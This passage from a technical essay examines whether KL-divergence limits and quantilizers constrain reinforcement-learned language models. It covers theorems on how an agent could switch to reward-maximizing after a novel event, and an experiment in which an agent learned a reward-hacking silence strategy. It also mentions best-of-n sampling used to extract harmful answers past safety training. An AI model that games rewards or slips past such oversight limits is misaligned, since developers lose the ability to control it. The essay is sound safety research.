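which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, compared with 6.9 for the 0.1% quantilizer. Many earlier papers treated this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, using a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many times the program draws, the best it can do is always return the better answer, which lies log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference. The old formula keeps growing with n. Mroueh proved the bound again under more realistic assumptions about the reward, including rewards that give several answers the same score.

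The cap holds only if every draw is counted. Beirami and colleagues note that other researchers use best-of-n to get past a model's safety training, by sampling repeatedly and keeping the most harmful answer. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, an attacker who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting one. The cap also applies to the sampling procedure itself and may not hold for a network trained to imitate its outputs, because the network only approximates the procedure. It can fit well on average and still be far off on one rare answer.

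### How often would the reference do harm?

Both kinds of limit depend on Q(A), the rate at which the reference model produces the event. Suppose one of the agents a base model can simulate has a prior weight of 1/1,000 and always steals money when it has access to an account. The base model then produces theft in at least one in 1,000 episodes with that access. A 0.1% quantilizer guarantees only that theft is at most 1,000 times as likely as under the base model, which here allows theft in every episode. If the thief's plans also score best, the quantilizer selects them every time without breaking its guarantee.

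The relevant rate is the one in deployment, with the prompt, tools and task length that the system will have. Text describing a theft is harmless in a short story but harmful when sent as commands to a banking system. Human demonstrations can also look safe because the people who gave them never had the opportunity to do much damage.

Measuring a small rate takes an enormous number of samples. If a developer reads a million outputs from the reference model and finds no disaster, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3 in a million. A 10-nat quantilizer could raise that to almost 7%, and a 10-nat KL limit could raise it to 84%. The developer would need some argument other than sampling to show that the rate is much lower.

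Nobody knows how to write down a trusted distribution, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers prompting a language model trained on human text to describe how a good person would do the task. A single sample is then about as safe and as useful as a random person who calls themselves good. Taking the best of many samples brings in people of rare ability, or a capable biologist on the best day of their life. It also makes it likelier that the output comes from something that isn't a person, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing makes a generative model more dangerous to the extent that it makes the model more powerful.

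A commenter on Jermyn's post answered that the purpose was to be safer than systems that don't imitate anything, and that the trade-off between strength and safety probably matters less than the chance that the training distribution was never safe. Another commenter's claim that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper bound is slightly too strong. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) allows unbounded costs and assumes only that their average under the reference distribution is at most 1. But when most of that average comes from disasters too rare to appear in any sample, this weaker assumption is just as hard to check.

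The guarantee also requires that the cost never be negative. An agent's actions can have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden harms, and in the reference distribution the two may cancel. If a quantilizer happens to keep the harms and drop the benefits, its expected cost is far more than 1/f times the original total, which was zero. For this reason, *When to use quantilization* concludes that only plain imitation has a worst-case guarantee on a fully general autonomous task. Quantilization suits narrower tasks, where it is enough to do somewhat better than a human demonstrator and where the reward and demonstrations together capture everything important.

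Some safety bounds add a term to the reference model's harm rate instead of multiplying it. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) bounds a fine-tuned model's harm rate by the sum of the safety-trained reference model's rate, the square root of twice the KL divergence, and a term for harmful passages that an automatic filter misses. This bound is informative only when the divergence is tiny. At 0.02 nats the square root adds 20 percentage points, and at 0.5 nats or more the bound allows a harm rate of 100%.

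### Long episodes

Divergence adds up over a text, so even a limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 21 nats over about 2,100 tokens. That is enough to make certain an event that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base model.

Limits on ratios multiply in the same way. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a method for keeping a model from copying protected text by holding it close to a safer model. In its strictest version, each token may become at most exp(k) times as likely as under the safer model, where k can vary by token, so the whole text may become at most exp(the sum of the k's) times as likely. If every token may become 1% likelier, the limit on how many times likelier the whole text may become is about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens and more than 10⁴³ for 10,000 tokens. To keep the total fixed, the method has to use smaller k's for longer texts.

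The paper mostly relies on a KL limit. It treats the worst-case limit as too restrictive for copyright, since courts have looked at the similarity of whole works rather than at one unlikely token. The worst-case limit is the better choice for a harm that takes a single command, such as deleting a company's backups.

Best-of-n has the same weakness when a program applies it to blocks of text in turn. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing among several candidates for each block gives a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with about a tenth as many samples. But if the program picks the best of 4 candidates for each of 20 blocks, a whole text can become up to 4²⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely, compared with at most 4 times as likely if it picks the best of 4 complete texts.

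Kosoy limits the harm over a whole process in which an agent makes a series of choices and each choice affects the next situation. The unknown harm is a penalty added to the reward at each step, and the agent maximizes reward while limiting how bad the total penalty can be in expectation. Kosoy shows that a computer can find the best such policy in a reasonable time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization here. The result requires the harm to be a sum of separate penalties. A fraud made of twenty steps, each innocent without the others, doesn't meet this condition unless the situation at the last step includes a record of the earlier ones.

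### When the reference moves

A limit on divergence from the base model is only useful if developers measure each training stage against the base model rather than the previous stage.

Repeated training weakens a divergence penalty if each stage measures divergence from the result of the previous one. One stage with penalty β multiplies each probability by exp(reward/β), before normalization, and a second stage with the same reward does so again. Two stages at β are therefore equivalent to one stage at β/2, and ten stages to one at β/10. In the chess example, an agent that wrote one game in a billion had only 0.002% of the probability after one stage with β at 0.1. A second stage would raise it to 33%, and a third to 99.99%.

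Limits on the divergence itself don't add across stages either. Suppose that two stages each have a limit of 2 nats and that both reward the one-in-a-billion event. The first stage can raise its probability to 11%, and the second can raise it from there to 97%. The final model is then about 20 nats from the base model, although the two limits total only 4. This can happen because the divergence is an average, and limits on averages don't combine predictably. A quantilizer with 2 nats per stage would cap the event at about 5 in 100 million after both stages, because it limits probability ratios, which multiply from one stage to the next.

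Standard training algorithms measure divergence from a much more recent model than the base model. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO), of which the popular GRPO is a variant, as the dominant algorithm. Its main safeguard compares the new model with the one that generated the current batch of answers. Once a sampled token's probability has risen or fallen by, say, 20%, the algorithm stops pushing it further. This is meant to keep each update small enough to be reliable, but it doesn't limit the total change since training began. If a token became 20% more likely in each of 100 rounds, its probability would rise by a factor of 83 million.

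Qi and colleagues point out that this rule blocks a token's probability from rising from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, although very little probability has moved, but lets a common token fall from 99% to 80%, although the model now behaves quite differently. They propose measuring the divergence at each position and allowing large jumps in rare tokens as long as the total shift is small. Their method trained more stably than GRPO and scored higher on a set of competition mathematics problems. They also describe two methods from 2025 that loosen the rule for rare tokens, by raising its upper limit or by continuing to push past it, because those tokens seem important for exploration and reasoning. However, a quantilizer's safety limit is supposed to prevent a hundredfold rise in a rare output.

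The paper's theory also gives a reason to expect more trouble with long answers. The expected improvement from an update has an error term that, in the worst case, grows with the square of the answer's length.

A developer using these published algorithms may add a separate penalty for divergence from a fixed model. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 teams trained without one, which suggests that large projects in 2026 don't always add it. Without the penalty, the only way to establish how far the finished model has moved from the base model is to measure it directly.

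### Rewards with heavy tails

A KL limit can also restrict how far a score can rise. Mroueh shows that if the reward under the reference model has tails no fatter than those of a normal distribution, a policy K nats away can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ measures the spread of the reward under the reference. At 10 nats, that is about 4.5σ. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this square-root pattern in 2023, and Mroueh attributes it to the bound, since measured curves often run close to it. A better training algorithm could not exceed the bound.

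A limit on divergence does not limit the average measured reward if the reference model's measured reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso write the measured reward U as the sum of the true value V and an error X. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average U and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

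The proof works by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise writes like the reference model, raises the average score by about 15 and diverges from the reference by 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers that score above a million, but only once in 100,000 answers, the average again rises by about 15, but the divergence is just 0.0003 nats. The more extreme the scores, the less divergence the same gain requires. If the chance of scoring above t were exp(−t) instead, both versions would raise the average by about 10 and need a divergence of about 10 nats, so more extreme scores would not reduce the divergence.

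Meanwhile, if the true value V has light tails, its average must approach the reference model's as the divergence goes to zero. The "catastrophe" of the title is that the model gets an enormous score without learning anything useful, because almost all its answers are the ones it would have given anyway. The theorem doesn't show that the rare high-scoring answers are dangerous, but it applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm. If the harm from the reference model's outputs has a heavy tail, a policy at a tiny KL divergence from that model can have an arbitrarily large expected harm. By contrast, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of the reference model's, even when the tail is heavy.

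The theorem applies to chatbots trained on whole answers, because it assumes that each token leads to a definite next state and that the reward depends only on the finished text. It doesn't cover an agent acting in an unpredictable environment. It also shows only that these policies exist, not that training finds them. With an ordinary penalty on divergence, Kwa and his co-authors think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow, and that the true value may grow with them. They are more pessimistic about training that holds divergence at a fixed target, as some early work did. A model trained this way can improve its answers, cheat more often or cheat more severely, and more severe cheating raises the reward with hardly any extra divergence. They expect the true value to end up near zero in that case, but they base this on a simplified model and don't prove it.

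To see whether real reward models behave this way, they examined two open ones, a small one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling would rate highly and found one that scored about 2.2, compared with the chat model's usual 0.3. Using that sequence in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. So for these reward models, the trick gains too little reward to justify the divergence it adds.

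The search covered a negligible part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the experiment measured the whole reward, so the tails of the error can only be inferred. Light tails also aren't sufficient for good results. The paper's theorem that weakening the penalty leads to ever higher true value also requires the error to be independent of the true value, and the paper suggests that this condition fails in practice. It cites earlier experiments in which optimizing small reward models eventually lowered true quality, even though reward models appear to have light tails, and suggests that answers with a high error may also tend to have undesirable features.

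A bounded reward, such as the pass-or-fail scores common in mathematics and programming, removes the problem that the theorem describes. For some tasks, though, bounding the reward would introduce a different error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so a trading agent whose reward stops falling past a certain loss has no reason to avoid larger losses.

### What a finite limit still forbids

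The best defence of KL limits comes from rearranging the event bound. If a model produces an event with probability p and its divergence from the reference is K nats, the reference must give that event a probability of at least exp(−(K + log 2)/p). An event with zero probability under the reference therefore can't happen at any finite divergence.

Taken literally, the last point has little practical use, because language models give almost every sequence some positive probability. The bound still restricts what a model does reliably. With a limit of 10 nats, anything the model does 99% of the time must be something the reference would do at least once in about 49,000 episodes. Anything it does half the time must have a probability of at least one in two billion under the reference. But if the model does something only 10% of the time, the bound falls to about one in 10⁴⁶, and at 1% it hardly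 excludes anything. The high-scoring sequence found by the search against Starling had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model, so it would practically never appear by chance, but a limit of 10 nats would allow it in about 0.8% of answers.

A limit on divergence protects best against abilities that the reference lacks. In the chess example with no engine games in the training records, playing a full game as the engine added 62 nats, so a model with a 10-nat limit could play like that in at most 17% of its games. This is a substantial restriction if the developer is worried that the model will become a consistently superhuman player. It helps much less if the worry is a single theft, because misbehaving in one episode in six would be enough to commit one. And if the reference already plays as the engine in one game out of 1,000, the 10-nat limit allows the model to do so in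 every game.

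## Can a reward-maximizing policy stay close to a model that imitates people?

A reward-maximizing policy can stay close to a model that imitates people and still behave as no person would, because the model gives some probability to things that the people never did. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell made this argument in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (preprint, 2024; Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025). They proved that a limit on divergence can fail to restrain a capable agent when the reference model is an ideal learner that has watched people, rather than the people themselves. They also trained a small agent on top of a real language model, and it found an easy but undesirable way to collect reward.

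### Distance from the copy and distance from the people

A developer who trusts a group of people would like to keep an agent's behaviour close to theirs. Usually the developer can't compute how likely those people are to take a given action, so they use an imitator trained on records of the people's behaviour as the reference. According to Proposition 1 in the paper, an agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the people.

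Suppose the people never delete a colleague's files, the imitator deletes them in one in 1,000 episodes, and the agent deletes them in one in 100. The people's divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats, and the agent's is 0.014 nats. The agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does something they would never do.

The gap arises because the two measurements average over different behaviour. The training loss for a base model averages over what people wrote, so giving a little probability to things nobody writes raises it very little, only 0.001 nats in this example. The penalty in reinforcement learning averages over what the agent does, and it compares the agent with the base model, including the probability the base model gives to things nobody writes. Neither measurement compares the agent with people.

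The divergence needed to make a policy do something people have never done grows slowly with the amount of data. A simple Bayesian imitator that has seen people decline a million chances to delete files would, by Laplace's rule of succession, assign deletion a probability of about one in a million. Making deletion certain would then take a divergence of 13.8 nats. With a billion declined chances, it would take 20.7 nats. Each thousandfold increase in data adds only 6.9 nats.

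### An optimizer that waits for something new

That calculation applies to situations that the imitator has seen many times. Cohen and colleagues were more concerned with new ones, and they assumed the best imitator that theory offers, Solomonoff induction. This ideal prediction method, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, considers every program that could have produced the data. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−length in bits), so shorter programs count for more, and then uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the programs that have predicted well. No computer can run it exactly. In the paper, it both imitates the people and predicts how the environment will respond to the agent.

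Theorem 1 concerns what happens after an unprecedented event, meaning one that has not occurred anywhere in the record so far. Take any level of reward short of the best that the predictor thinks possible. Some policy is expected to exceed that level, and its total divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is less than

(ℓ(goal) + ℓ(event) + ℓ(target) + d) × ln 2 nats

Here ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the item in brackets, and d is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The target is the number that sets how good a policy has to be. The time remaining doesn't appear, though a description of the goal may have to include the date when the score becomes final.

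Suppose an imitator has learned from years of records how a clerk answers a company's email. For any program that predicts the clerk well, a slightly longer program makes the same predictions until the first email dated 2030, then predicts whatever actions would put the most money in the company's account. Data from before 2030 can't favour either program, so their relative weight stays what it was before training. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the shorter one.

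The same trick works for every program in the imitator's collection, so the programs that switch to maximizing hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight between them when the event occurs. At that point the imitator contains the maximizer as one of its agents, and by the mixture bound, selecting it produces a divergence of at most ln(1/2^−Δ) = Δ × ln 2 nats.

The formula includes a target because the maximizer searches for better and better policies and has no way to determine when it has found the best one, so it stops when it reaches the target. For technical reasons, the target is the desired reward multiplied by the probability that the predictor assigned to the whole record so far, a probability that is tiny after a long history. Any target just below the optimum will do, so it can be rounded to keep its description short. For a record of a billion bits, a few significant digits and an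 exponent are enough, which take a few dozen bits in all.

The result fits Korbak and colleagues' interpretation of KL-penalized training as Bayesian updating. Even if an imitative model's training data never shows the clerk maximizing anything, the model still assigns a small probability to the clerk being about to start, and the reward acts as evidence that raises that probability.

### How large is the bound?

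The preprint divides the sum of description lengths by log 2, but the proof requires multiplying by it. With natural logarithms, that gives 1.44 nats per bit instead of 0.69. The preprint's limit on the divergence still holds, but it is about twice as high as the one the proof gives. For a total description length of 1,000 bits, the preprint's formula gives a limit of 1,443 nats instead of 693.

Neither number is small next to a limit of 10 or 20 nats. A total limit of 20 nats is only 29 bits, or less than four characters of text, which is too little to describe a useful goal, let alone cover the constant d. A limit that grows with the length of the task is much weaker. At 0.01 nats per token, the limit for an agent that writes a million tokens is 10,000 nats, or about 14,400 bits, which is enough for a program of 1,800 characters. Theorem 1 is therefore most concerning when developers limit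 the average divergence per token and let the agent run for a long time.

The bound is also most useful when the goal has a short description. Writing out a learned reward model with tens of millions of weights would take hundreds of millions of bits, and a bound that large rules out almost nothing. But if the agent can observe its reward as a number, the description can be short, because the program needs only an instruction to make the sum of those numbers large.

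The formula gives an upper limit on the divergence, so the true value could be lower. A program that predicts people well may already contain much of the information needed to describe a goal such as earning money, in which case switching to pursuing that goal takes fewer extra bits. Nobody has estimated how many fewer.

### Why more demonstrations barely help

The agent can wait for the event. If its policy behaves exactly like the imitator until then, all of the allowed divergence is left for afterwards. If the goal isn't urgent, the agent loses little by waiting.

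The event can be as ordinary as the record reaching a certain length for the first time, provided that the length has a short description. After a trillion tokens, the next power of ten is ten trillion, or 10¹³, and writing down the exponent takes about 4 bits. If the record were a trillion times longer, the next power of ten would be 10²⁵, and the exponent would take about 5 bits. Waiting for ten times as much history is impractical, but the next number with two significant digits is never more than 10% further on, and specifying those digits adds about 6 or 7 bits.

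Proposition 2 states more generally that, as the record grows, the description length of the simplest event still to come increases more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. The proposition doesn't limit how long the wait for that event may be, so the extremely slow growth is partly due to events too distant to matter. But the powers of ten already show that if a divergence limit is loose enough for the agent to switch to maximizing after some simple new event, a much larger collection of demonstrations will hardly change that in practice. A developer also can't treat the extra demonstrations as a reason to loosen the limit.

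Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence makes things worse. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to any one event. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that are optimal for the reward, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. With a limit of 0.05, an agent could act as a person would 95% of the time and as an unrestrained maximizer the other 5%. A finite KL limit against a perfect copy would rule out anything the people never do, so Cohen and colleagues attribute the weakness of KL limits to the imitator. They propose a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

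### Does normal behaviour generalize as well as reward?

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter questioned whether imitation handles new situations any worse than reinforcement learning, which also has limits. The commenter argued that if a system can reasonably extrapolate from past rewards to a future reward, it can probably also extrapolate from past normal behaviour to normal behaviour in a new situation.

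The reply was that a person might happily give a high reward for winning a game of chess, arriving safely at a destination or curing malaria, even if they would never take the steps that led there. The replier agreed that people want only limited extrapolation, but saw plenty of room for AI systems to achieve normal goals in abnormal ways.

Both sides are discussing how well a system can guess what is normal, but Theorem 1 holds even when the guess is right. The imitator in the proof can be right to give a 99.9999% probability that the clerk will still be a clerk in 2030. An agent trained for reward needs only the remaining one-in-a-million chance that the clerk does something else, which it can select with a divergence of 13.8 nats. To prevent that switch, the imitator would have to rule it out almost completely, and generalizing well on average doesn't produce that much confidence.

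The commenter's point applies more strongly to the agent's goal, which the theorem assumes the agent knows exactly in every possible situation. A real reward model is a learned copy of human judgement, so it also has to extrapolate. In a new situation, an agent following such a model might not pursue anything as coherent as the theorem's maximizer does. It would pursue whatever the reward model's errors happened to favour there, which is not very reassuring.

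*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also starts from the problem that reinforcement learners can earn high reward in new ways that nobody intended. It studies a Bayesian agent that believes its reward could be a very large negative number, although the real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, the agent becomes averse to the risk of trying new schemes. Its own uncertainty discourages new behavior, whereas in the earlier theorem the imitator's uncertainty leaves room for it. This result is also theoretical and concerns Bayesian agents in general environments, so it leaves open how a trained language model would behave.

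### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of their argument on a language model, the base version of Mistral's open model Mixtral-8x7B. The model plays a student in a written conversation, and the agent plays the teacher. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier rates how positive the reply is, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that rating as its reward. An episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens.

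The reward stands in for the imperfect measures that developers use in practice. In ordinary conversations, a student sounding happy is a plausible sign of good teaching, but few people would want a teacher to maximize how happy students sound.

The agent's reference model was also Mixtral. The agent was a single layer of adjustable weights that took Mixtral's internal state as input and shifted its scores for the next token. At first, the researchers used a constant penalty per token for divergence, as developers commonly do, but they couldn't find a good setting. Once the agent found a strategy that earned enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. So they designed the network to keep its total divergence over an episode within a budget, which they raised gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats.

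A fixed budget also makes runs easier to compare. Lambert notes that training towards a target divergence has the same advantage, because runs with different random seeds end at the same divergence.

The researchers did three training runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned to collect much less reward than the others. This is reasonable for a study of what strong pressure towards reward can do within a budget, but it means that the 10-nat results describe only the three runs in which training succeeded.

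With 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the agent learned to make the teacher say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Silent exchanges can still earn more total reward than friendly ones because they use fewer tokens. If a silent exchange takes 8 tokens and a friendly one takes 50, a 256-token episode has room for 32 silent exchanges worth 16 points, or five friendly ones worth at most 5. The agent also switched the transcript from double to single spacing, which let it fit in more exchanges.

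Most of the divergence came at the beginning, when the agent established the silence. Continuing the silence added little, because after several empty turns Mixtral itself predicted another. The change in spacing also added divergence almost entirely once. The chess example had the same pattern. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent couldn't switch to single spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it still used almost the whole limit to move towards silence, with moderate success.

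The network's design may explain part of the early budget use. Before any training, the network is set to use one-sixteenth of its remaining budget on the next token, and at that rate almost two-thirds of the budget would be gone after 16 tokens. Training can change this rate. The design doesn't explain why staying silent used so little of the budget, because that depends on Mixtral.

### Longer conversations and an outside judge

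Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens, with the same total budgets. The average divergence per token fell by half, from 0.078 to 0.039 nats for the 20-nat agents. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. If per-token divergence determined how strange the behaviour looks, the longer conversations would have looked more normal. A longer conversation mostly adds more text from after the switch. The researchers advise anyone who fine-tunes language models to consider the total divergence, not the average per token.

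GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, also compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the agent with less training for reward and usually rated that agent less predictable.

| Pair | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
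| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals are ±2.2 to ±5.1 percentage points, about what 300 comparisons per pair would give. They reflect the number of transcripts, not the variation between the few training runs. Still, the gaps are large, and a reader of the transcripts could easily see without a judge that a silent teacher is worse than a talking one.

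The comparison with real people rests on the researchers' guess that fewer than one in 22,000 real teaching conversations, the ratio for 10 nats, have a teacher who repeatedly answers a student's remarks with nothing. If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral learned from, even though it is at most 10 nats from Mixtral, which would be an example of Proposition 1 in a real model. The guess is sensible, but the 22,000 figure applies to something the agent does every time, and the 10-nat agent was only moderately successful at staying silent. If it stayed silent in only half its episodes, the event bound would require such silence to occur in fewer than one in two billion real conversations to support the same conclusion.

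### What kind of agent did the training select?

The experiment is evidence against the idea that a penalty on divergence keeps a model from bizarre solutions. The forum post with the burning building, *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base*, makes an exception for strategies that have already succeeded during training, and silence was such a strategy. The base model must already have given some probability to an empty turn. Each empty turn earned reward, so training made them more common until they filled the conversation.

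The same post says that people want a small change in the distribution over outcomes, not over actions. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* had a similar idea. They compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which a tiny change to a picture causes a large error in a classifier, and suggested measuring divergence at several scales, including on summaries of the text. The commenter suspected that strange, low-divergence texts would have strange summaries, but said this needed testing. Summarizing merges texts, so it can't increase divergence, and an agent 10 nats from the base model will produce summaries at most 10 nats from the base model's. The idea could therefore work only if the limit on the summaries were tighter than the limit on the text.

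The agent wasn't a strong optimizer. It didn't search for unusual strategies while it was running, and it showed no skill at the task beyond what Mixtral already had. The search took place during six million steps of training, which produced a dull habit that happened to score well. The experiment therefore shows that a small total divergence can completely change a character's manner and exploit a flaw in the reward, but it provides no evidence that the same budget could produce an agent that plans.

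Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. Their theoretical argument requires an imitator that keeps some probability on things people never do, especially simple things, and an agent that can find and amplify them. The silent teacher supports both. The argument also requires that maximizing reward be simple to describe, so that the imitator can't rule it out. The experiment doesn't test this, because silence is simple whether or not it maximizes reward. The experiment also had no unprecedented event, and the agent started moving towards silence in the first few turns.

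The paper's abstract also describes all leading language models as agents regularized to a purely predictive base, which doesn't fit models from teams that now train without the divergence penalty. Lambert presents an example run without any penalty, in which the divergence from the reference model rises and then wanders, and he calls this shape healthy. Such a run has no limit on divergence for an agent to get around.

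The theorem differs most from current systems in its use of an ideal predictor. The researchers defend this predictor as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and they argue that its failure should make people wary as machine learning systems become more careful and open-minded. This is a reason to expect the problem to grow, but it doesn't show how large the problem is in any given network. A network may even be less careful than the ideal in ways that let an agent behave strangely with less divergence from it. Mixtral's tendency to fall silent could be an example.

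Solomonoff induction also ignores how long a program takes to run, so it gives a slow program the same weight as a fast one of the same length. The maximizer in the proof has a short description, but it finds its policy by searching through possible sequences of actions and observations, which would take an astronomical amount of computation. A neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't contain that maximizer, only optimizers whose choices it can compute, perhaps with the help of reasoning written out over many tokens.

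## Do base models hold strong problem solvers that a small change can bring out?

A few nats of divergence can select a strong agent only if the base model already gives that agent's texts an appreciable probability. The invented chess records met this condition because an engine had played one game in 1,000. Nobody knows the share of strong solvers in a real base model, so we need experiments to find out whether it contains any. The most useful experiments test chess networks and language models that solve mathematics problems. They measure how well a model solves problems, not how hard it pursues a goal.

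### Is prediction capped at human ability?

People wrote most of the text that base models learn from, and people have limited abilities. Jermyn argued in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that one sample from such a model is about as able as a random person, and so is very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Asking for more ability makes the simulated author rarer and less human. Picking the best of 1,000 samples adds about 10 bits of selection but takes 1,000 times as much computing, so Jermyn thinks a developer would probably do better to train a larger model.

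A commenter suggested getting around this by always asking for a merely good biologist while repeatedly adding the model's own outputs to its training data, so that the good biologist it simulates slowly improves. Jermyn did not find this very comforting, because a smooth path could lead from an average person to a dangerous model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, took the opposing view in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued that predicting the next word of everything on the internet can take more ability than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. In one of his examples, each line of a list gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the line "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a predictor reading from left to right gets to 8,633 first and has to factor it. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than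 being a human, and that it would be surprising if a network trained on it ended up thinking as humans do.

This is a sound argument about the task, but it doesn't show how well any particular network performs it. No known method factors the product of two very large primes quickly, so a language model will spread its probability over many possible answers and incur some loss. A network can also be better at prediction than any author and still write like authors of ordinary ability. For example, predicting a weak chess player's mistakes is harder than making them, but a network that predicts them perfectly plays weak chess.

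The two positions are therefore compatible. Jermyn describes a typical sample, and Yudkowsky describes what the network may have to compute to produce it. The divergence needed to select a strong solver depends on the probability that the base model gives to that solver's texts, which neither of them describes. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to think that the network has abilities no single author has, but a base model might hardly ever use them all in one text.

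### Chess networks that outplay their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that an ideal imitator can't outperform the best expert it learned from if it samples its moves from the learned distribution unchanged. Their proof assumes that each example comes from a randomly chosen expert. The imitator then learns the average of the experts' behaviour, so its average reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest. Zhang and colleagues note that the result may fail if some experts are more likely to appear in the situations they handle best.

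Sampling at a low temperature removes this limit. Temperature controls how strongly a program favours the most likely options, and near zero it always takes the most likely one. Suppose three players each find the best move in two-thirds of positions but fail in different positions. In every position, two of the three then choose the best move. An imitator of all three that samples normally plays that move 67% of the time, while one that takes the most likely move plays it every time.

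To test this, Zhang, Zhu and their co-authors trained three networks with 50 million parameters each on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, one on games by players up to 1300 and one on games by players up to 1500. The training data included no board positions or rules. Each network played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players up to 1500 did not outperform the players in its data.

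Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the expected chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The researchers suspect that the third network failed to improve because stronger players make more similar moves, which leaves fewer individual mistakes for a vote to cancel. By their measure, moves in common positions did become less varied as the rating limit rose. Another explanation is that a network of this size, playing without a board, can't do much better than 1500, since none of the three did. The researchers also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

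The paper measures strength in rating points and doesn't report divergence. In the example with three players, always taking the most likely move adds log(1.5), or 0.41 nats, of divergence per move, or about 16 nats over 40 moves. Selecting one of the three players for the whole game would add at most 1.1 nats. Sharpening keeps adding divergence because the base model continues to assign probability to mistakes at every move.

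Skill can also change without any change to the sampling. Karvonen computed a direction in his networks' internal state that separates strong players from weak ones, then added it while the network played 5,000 games against the weakest setting of Stockfish. In games that began with random moves, this multiplied the larger network's win rate by up to 2.6, from 16.7% to about 43%. The gain was slight in ordinary games, and subtracting the direction made play much worse. Adding the direction mostly restored skill that the random opening had suppressed, and the network's win rate stayed below the 69.6% it reached from a normal opening.

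In the chess network Maia-2, the stated player rating has a similar effect. Jiao and colleagues collected positions where the network blunders when given a low rating but finds the best move when given a higher one. In these positions, its first choice is the best move 14.4% of the time for ratings below 1200 and 89.4% for ratings from 1800 to 1999. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters, accuracy for the lowest ratings rose to 82.8%. Strengthening internal features linked to the relevant chess concepts instead raised it to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

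These numbers overstate how much a rating usually matters, because the researchers chose positions where the network's move changes with the rating. The retraining used the network's own best play as its target, so it taught the simulated weak players to move as the simulated strong ones already did. The experiment supports the idea that the network contains a strong player that is easy to select, but it provides no evidence of one stronger than the network's top rating. The accuracy figures can't be converted to nats, because they depend only on which move ranks first, not on its probability.

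### Sharper sampling from an unchanged model

Chess networks are small, and their training data contains only chess. For language models, much of the evidence comes from mathematics, where reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers has produced large gains. If a base model could match those gains without that training, it must already contain the solver.

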